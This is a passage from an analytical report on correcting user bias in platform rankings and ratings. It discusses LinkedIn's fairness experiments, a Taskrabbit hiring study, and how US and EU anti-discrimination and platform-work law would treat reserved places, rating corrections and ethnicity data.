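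The team first looked for a correction that did not use gender. By their measure, the gap between men and women was 13.3%, and the best gender-blind method they list reduced it by only 2.6 percentage points. Adjusting the scores separately for men and women removed the gap in offline tests. In a live test that gave some members the old algorithm and others the corrected one, the adjustment reduced the gap and increased clicks and other actions on profiles by 2%. Women also accepted 23.4% of connection requests instead of 20.3%, and did not report more unwanted ones.

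The same correction would not help Mina. LinkedIn adjusted its scores until they matched what users did. If users report 85% of Mina's jobs as good, a score of 0.85 already matches her ratings and would not be adjusted, even if all of her work is good. This correction works when the algorithm underestimates how users respond to a group, but it does not remove bias in the responses themselves.

### LinkedIn's re-ranking of recruiter searches

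The largest live test of a fair ranking in this literature was on another LinkedIn product, which recruiters use to search for job candidates. An algorithm ranks the candidates by how likely each is to lead to a successful hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a step that reorders the results so that each gender's share near the top matches its share among everyone who meets the search criteria.

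If women make up a share *p* of the qualified candidates, the first *j* places must include at least *pj* women, rounded down, and should include no more than *pj*, rounded up. The same applies to men. The algorithm fills one place at a time. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from that group. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

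For the six applicants in Singh and Joachims's example, this would alternate men and women, starting with a man. The women's average exposure would be 0.47, which is 25% less than the men's 0.63. When the platform sorts by score, women get 45% less exposure than men. A representative list can still leave a gap in exposure, in this case because the man ranks higher in each pair.

In 2018, LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom got the reordered results. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. Before the change, the less well represented gender in a search typically had about 77% of its proportional share of the top 100 places, and afterwards it had about 99%. (The 77% and 99% figures are converted from the paper's logarithmic measure.) Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number that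 got a positive answer changed by a statistically significant amount. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all recruiters using the product.

This is good evidence that the reordering did not noticeably harm recruiters, at least as measured by messages. The reason is unclear, but the candidates who moved up may have been nearly as good as those they replaced, or the original scores may have underrated them. The published results leave out whether recruiters contacted or hired more people from the group that moved up. Both halves of the test drew on the same candidates, so the test was better suited to measuring effects on recruiters than on candidates.

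#### Other live tests

Platforms often run live tests without measuring fairness. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviewed research on recommenders that learn from users' reactions to the system's own recommendations. Of the studies reviewed, 54% measured only performance, 17% only fairness and 29% both. Live tests and industry studies were the most likely to measure performance.

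*Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval* (2026) reports a live test that measured exposure, although the change tested was a better way of finding videos, not a fairness rule. Over seven days, views of videos that had previously had fewer than 5,000 views rose by 279%, while views of those with more than 100,000 fell by 2%. Likes, shares and similar reactions rose by 0.08%. Because less popular videos gained exposure with no measurable loss to users, the old system was probably inside the front. The results don't show whether any group of creators gained.

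### When employers have preferences of their own

More exposure helps providers only if users then choose them. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested this with 1,079 online participants who acted as employers. Each participant saw three lists of ten workers and picked four from each list in order of preference. The jobs were moving assistance, event staffing and shopping. The workers' names were invented, but their work records came from real Taskrabbit profiles. Three workers on every list were women.

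Some participants saw the workers in Taskrabbit's order, and others saw them in an order produced by LinkedIn's method. The table shows the share of women among the workers participants chose. This share would be 30% if gender and rank made no difference and all profiles were equally good.

| Job | First choice, Taskrabbit's order | First choice, fair order | All four choices, Taskrabbit's order | All four choices, fair order |
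|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 32.9% |

The fair order greatly increased women's chances of being the first choice, which matters most on a platform where the user hires one person. It had a smaller effect on all four choices together. Much of the gain came from dropping Taskrabbit's order, since a random order raised women's share of first choices for moving jobs to 22%.

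To separate the participants' own preferences from differences between the workers, the researchers showed other participants the same profiles with the genders swapped. In Taskrabbit's order, the three workers in the minority got 17.3% of first choices for moving jobs when they appeared as men and 10.3% when they appeared as women. For shopping, they got 16.1% as men and 20.7% as women, so participants did not favour men for every job.

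The fair order did not remove these preferences. For moving jobs, the same three profiles got 26.2% of all choices when shown as men and 23.3% when shown as women in Taskrabbit's order. In the fair order, they got 30.9% and 28.5%, so the gap shrank only from 2.9 to 2.4 percentage points.

The fair order also helped women less when their work records were shorter than men's. In one set of profiles, where the men had done far more jobs on average, it raised women's share of all choices for moving jobs only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In a set where the records looked similar, the share rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. A fair order may therefore do little for a group whose records are short because of past neglect, such as the Black teachers on the education platform.

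The participants were not hiring anyone for themselves, and no worker did a job, so the experiment cannot show whether the fair order led to better or worse service. Some participants also said they had deliberately favoured one group for one job to make up for passing it over in another. Employers who hire for a single job could not do this.

Still, the results are a reason to doubt that reserved places would work as well on a platform with names and photos as they do in Smit and Santos's model. LinkedIn lets recruiters hide both, and a service platform could hide them until the user has booked. That might make the choice fairer, but the user would still meet the cleaner before rating her, so the rating could still be biased.

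## What the law allows a platform to do

Smit and Santos describe equal treatment as the status quo, which platforms keep "for implementation or political reasons", but the law is also a reason. In the United States, a platform that reserves places by race has a serious chance of losing a lawsuit, while one that ranks everybody by biased ratings risks much less. European Union law is more open to favouring a disadvantaged group, but a new directive requires member states to stop many platforms from inferring providers' ethnicity, and a platform can't reserve places for a group without knowing who belongs to it. The leading cases concern jobs, university places and grants rather than search results, so applying them to *k*<sub>M</sub> involves some guesswork.

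### Two kinds of claim in American law

*Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. *Disparate impact* means using a rule that ignores those traits but still harms one group disproportionately, without a good enough reason. Dora can allege disparate treatment if a platform reserves places for Mina's group, while Mina can allege disparate impact if the platform ranks them both by biased ratings.

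The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work. Knappenberger (2026) summarises the traditional test in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The worker shows that a specific policy caused a significant disparity, the employer shows that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, and the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Ratings do serve a purpose, since they give providers a reason to work well, so Mina's best argument would be at the third step, where she could point to the home-services platform whose racial gap disappeared with a thumbs-up scale.

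But Title VII protects employees, and most platforms treat their providers as independent contractors. Courts look at how much control the company has, whatever the contract calls the worker. A driver whose fares and routes come from an app is more likely to count as an employee than a cleaner who sets her own prices and hours.

Contractors can use a different law, 42 U.S.C. §1981, which gives everyone the same right as White citizens to make and enforce contracts. It covers only intentional racial discrimination. So if Dora and Mina are both contractors, Dora may have a federal claim against places reserved by race, but Mina has almost no federal claim against a neutral ranking that uses biased ratings. State law may give Mina a stronger claim.

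#### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government has also largely stopped helping people in Mina's position. In April, the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025) told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) quotes the order's argument that such liability "all but requires" businesses to engage in "racial balancing" to avoid being sued. That overstates the problem for ratings, because a platform can also respond by changing how it collects them.

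In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, Knappenberger reports, and issued an opinion that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. Under the office's reading, disparate impact covers only practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Almost any use of customer ratings would pass under this reading. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

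None of this repeals the 1991 amendment. Workers can still sue, and courts don't have to follow the Justice Department's reading. The executive order also asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. State protection may therefore face challenges too.

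### The lawsuit over Uber's ratings

Thomas Liu, an Asian American driver in San Diego, lost access to Uber after his average rating fell below the local minimum, which the news site 48 Hills reported as 4.6 stars. He told the site that passengers cancelled after seeing his face in the app or asked in a hostile way where he was from. In October 2020 he sued, arguing that Uber knew passengers' ratings were prone to discrimination and used them anyway (Eidelson, 2020, *Uber sued by non-white drivers alleging race-biased ratings lead to firings*). Uber called the suit "flimsy" and said it took steps to reduce bias.

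The judge, Vince Chhabria, dismissed the first version in March 2021 but let Liu try again. He wrote that he could "readily imagine" a successful claim of this kind, according to *Uber Discriminates Against Minority Drivers by Relying on Star Ratings*. Liu then submitted a survey of 20,000 drivers, but Chhabria found that it still didn't adequately support the alleged racial disparity, as Bloomberg Law's *Uber Again Wins Race Bias Class Action Dismissal in California* (2022) reports.

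Liu then appealed. The EEOC supported the appeal in its brief, *Liu v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2023), arguing that a complaint needs only facts that make a disparate impact plausible and that Liu had supplied them. In June 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Uber. According to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Driver Gets New EEOC Boost in Customer-Ratings Bias Appeal* (2024), the EEOC supported Liu's request for a rehearing by the full court, saying that the three-judge panel had demanded too much so early in the case.

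These rulings did not find that Uber's ratings were fair. Liu lost because he couldn't show a disparity in removals, and Uber had the removal records. A small bias in ratings could well produce a large disparity in removals. Suppose drivers' average ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on 4.79 for White drivers and 4.72 for the others, as on the home-services platform. A minimum of 4.6 would then remove about 3% of White drivers and 12% of the others. A gap of 0.07 stars, which few passengers would notice, would make the second group about four times as likely to lose their work.

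Which drivers a court compares also matters. According to Wiessner (2024), in *Uber beats lawsuit alleging race bias in driver ratings*, the lawsuit lacked proof that Uber removed non-White drivers at a higher rate than White drivers with low ratings. Taken literally, that comparison would miss bias in the ratings themselves. Uber could remove everyone below 4.6 and still remove far more non-White drivers, because the bias affects who falls below 4.6.

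### Could an American platform reserve places by race?

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully considered race in admissions. The decision rested on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public bodies, and on a statute that covers institutions receiving federal money. Neither normally applies to a private platform, but §1981 does, and opponents of racial preferences soon sued under it.

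The most relevant case is the Eleventh Circuit's *American Alliance for Equal Rights v. Fearless Fund Management, LLC* (2024). Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm, ran a contest offering four $20,000 grants to businesses at least 51% owned by Black women. Two of the three appeals judges held that the contest probably violated §1981 and ordered a preliminary injunction to stop it. They treated the contest as a contract because winners gave the fund publicity rights in return for the money. They also confirmed that §1981 protects White people and covers people who are still seeking a contract.

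The fund argued that its contest was a lawful remedy for past exclusion. The Supreme Court allowed such remedies in employment in 1979 and 1987, if they address a "manifest" racial imbalance and don't "unnecessarily trammel" other people's rights or create an "absolute bar" to their advancement. The Eleventh Circuit assumed that this exception could apply outside employment, but found that the contest did not qualify because only Black women could enter.

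Reserved places are less extreme. With *k*<sub>M</sub> at 3 on a list of 20, Dora can still appear in the other 17 places, and her share of the jobs in the earlier illustration falls by about 7.5%, from 1/37 to 1/40. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court even upheld a training programme that set aside half of its openings for Black workers. So a platform that reserved places would have an argument that Fearless Fund didn't have.

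But relying on it would be unwise. Dora could reply that three places are closed to her because of her race. The Eleventh Circuit expressly left open whether the exception for remedies survived the admissions ruling. Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance* reports that the EEOC has withdrawn its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, concluding that it conflicted with Title VII. The Fearless Fund decision binds courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, as Patterson Belknap's *Fearless Fund Decision May Impact Race-Based Grantmaking* (2024) points out, but a national platform operates in those states too.

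Section 1981 doesn't cover sex discrimination, so a platform that reserved places for women among independent contractors would avoid liability under it, though state law might still forbid the practice.

### Positive action in Europe

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, much as American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. The EU's 2000 directive on racial equality covers access to self-employment as well as to jobs, so Mina would not lose her protection just because she is a contractor. A ranking based on biased ratings could count as indirect discrimination unless the platform showed that the ranking was an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim.

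The equality directives also let member states keep or adopt *positive action*, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for a group's disadvantages. This permission applies to states, so a private platform would also need a basis in national law.

The Court of Justice has set limits, mainly in cases about women in public employment. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule that let the employer choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a preference for less qualified candidates. But in *Badeck* (2000) it accepted a scheme that gave women at least half of certain training places and guaranteed interviews to qualified women.

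A place on a list is more like an interview than a job, because the user still chooses. Reserved places also go only to well-rated providers, so the platform isn't knowingly passing over better candidates. Those features would help the platform in court. But *k*<sub>M</sub> works automatically and doesn't allow the individual assessment that led the court to uphold the rule in *Marschall*.

In Great Britain, section 158 of the Equality Act 2010 permits proportionate steps to help a group that an organisation reasonably thinks is disadvantaged. Section 159, which covers recruitment and promotion, is stricter and allows a preference only between equally qualified people, and only if the employer has no general policy of favouring the group. If a court treated search results as part of recruitment, reserving a fixed number of places for the group would look very much like such a policy.

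### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers platforms that organise paid work and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. That includes ride and delivery apps, and could include a home-cleaning app that does more than carry cleaners' adverts. The directive excludes services whose main purpose is sharing assets, so Airbnb's home rentals appear to fall outside it. Equinet (2024), the network of European equality bodies, stresses that most of the directive's rules on algorithms apply to the self-employed as well as to employees.

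These rules require a platform to tell providers that it uses customers' evaluations, and to explain the main factors in its automated decisions and how much each one counts. It would presumably also have to disclose reserved places. A person must make any decision to close an account, and the provider can ask for a review and get a written answer within two weeks. Under such rules, Liu could have asked Uber to justify his removal without first proving anything about other drivers.

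At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how its automated decisions affect people, including equal treatment at work where that applies. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must change the system or, if necessary, stop using it. However, Article 7 forbids platforms to process personal data through these systems to infer racial or ethnic origin, among other traits. Sex and age are not among the traits it lists. Researchers studying bias have used software to guess ethnicity from names and photos, but a platform may not do this with its drivers, even to check for discrimination. The maximum fines are those of the EU's general data protection law, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

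Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting the directive into national law. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by the day before the deadline, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. A directive binds states rather than companies, so providers elsewhere generally can't enforce it against a private platform until their own country puts it into national law.

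### Finding out who belongs to which group

Smit and Santos assume that a platform can infer each provider's group from the identification they supply at sign-up. That is plausible for sex and age, but passports and driving licences rarely state ethnicity, so the platform would have to ask providers or guess.

Asking providers their ethnicity is more accurate than inferring it, and the ban in Article 7 does not cover asking. But EU data protection law treats ethnicity as sensitive, so a platform normally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to record it. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful when the platform controls the provider's income. Many providers may decline to answer, and if reserved places depend on the answer, some will have a reason to lie.

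The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has an exception that lets developers process sensitive data to find and correct bias in high-risk AI systems, which include some systems for allocating work. Developers may use the exception only if other data isn't enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the exception and delaying the high-risk rules, so a platform would need to check the current text. The exception does not clearly override the ban on inferring ethnicity. British law lets organisations process ethnicity data to monitor equality, but not to make decisions about particular people. A platform could therefore use the data to measure the bias, but not to decide which cleaners get reserved places.

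If a platform guesses who belongs to the marginalised group, it can reserve places for the wrong people, especially when the group is small. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cleaners belong to the group and software classifies 85% of each group correctly. It labels 220 cleaners as marginalised, 85 correctly and 135 wrongly, so most of the reserved places would go to people outside the group. The errors would also make the platform understate the bias. If users rate the marginalised group's good work as good 15 percentage points less often than other cleaners' good work, the gap between the two groups as labelled by the software would be only about 5.5 points. A platform that relied on this figure would reserve too few places.

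The right way to label a provider's group depends on what the label is for. Users react to how a provider looks or sounds, so an outsider's guess may be a good basis for measuring users' bias, as in the study where people labelled freelancers' profile photos. But it's a poor basis for deciding who may have a reserved place, since a provider can hardly accept that a stranger's impression of her face determines whether she qualifies.

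### The legal risk of four designs

The table gives a rough assessment for a platform that wants to correct a bias linked to race or ethnicity.

| Design | Uses group membership to rank | Risk in the United States | Risk in the European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved places (*k*<sub>M</sub>) | Yes | High | Moderate, if the platform can lawfully get the data |
| Proportional minimums | Yes | High | Moderate to high, with the same data problem |
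| Correcting ratings by group | Yes | High | Uncertain, with the same data problem |
| Changing the rating scale for everyone | No | Low | Low |

Proportional minimums are harder to defend than reserved places because they follow the group's share of the pool whether or not users are biased, which makes them look like balancing for its own sake. With reserved places, a platform can set the number, *k*<sub>M</sub>, to offset a bias it has measured and lower that number as the bias fades. LinkedIn introduced representative rankings for all recruiters, but those rankings used gender, so they are no precedent for using race.

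American law is particularly restrictive about correcting employees' ratings by group, even though this may seem more modest than changing the ranking rule. The 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex when selecting people for jobs or promotion. It is unclear whether a customer rating counts as such a test, but adding 0.3 stars to every Black driver's average is close to the kind of adjustment Congress meant to forbid.

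Changing the scale is much safer, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) helps explain why. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had done well. The Court ruled for the White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed, but added that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. Replacing stars with thumbs for all future jobs is like designing a test, while rewriting past scores by race is closer to what New Haven did.

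### Is correcting a measured bias a form of equal treatment?

The case for saying yes is that a 4.7 from Mina's users reflects the same quality of work as a 5.0 from Dora's, so adding 0.3 to Mina's score applies one standard to both. On this view, the platform is removing the influence of race that users brought into the ranking, so Dora loses only an advantage that came from their prejudice.

The main objection to correcting ratings by group is that the bias is an average for Mina's group, and some providers in it may have no false reports. Suppose each good job by a marginalised provider has a 5% chance of being falsely reported. After 20 good jobs, about 36% of these providers (0.95<sup>20</sup>) will have no false reports, but a correction by group will raise their scores too. American courts have refused to let employers treat individuals according to group averages, even accurate ones.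 In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer charged women more for their pensions because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted that this was true on average but ruled against the employer, because many women would not live longer than the average man.

The raw ratings also treat Mina according to her group, because some users mark her down for belonging to it, so that objection doesn't show that the raw ratings are fair. But it explains why, at least in the United States, a platform that admits to adjusting scores by race is in more legal danger than one that passes on its users' prejudice. The platform must also prove how much of the gap is bias, and a court may be less willing than an economist to accept an estimate.

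A correction based on each provider's own work would avoid most of this. For example, if an Uber driver's ratings are much lower than the phone data on his driving would predict, the platform could give the ratings less weight. It could use the same formula for every driver without knowing anyone's race. That would be equal treatment on either view, but it can correct only for the parts of the service that a phone can measure.
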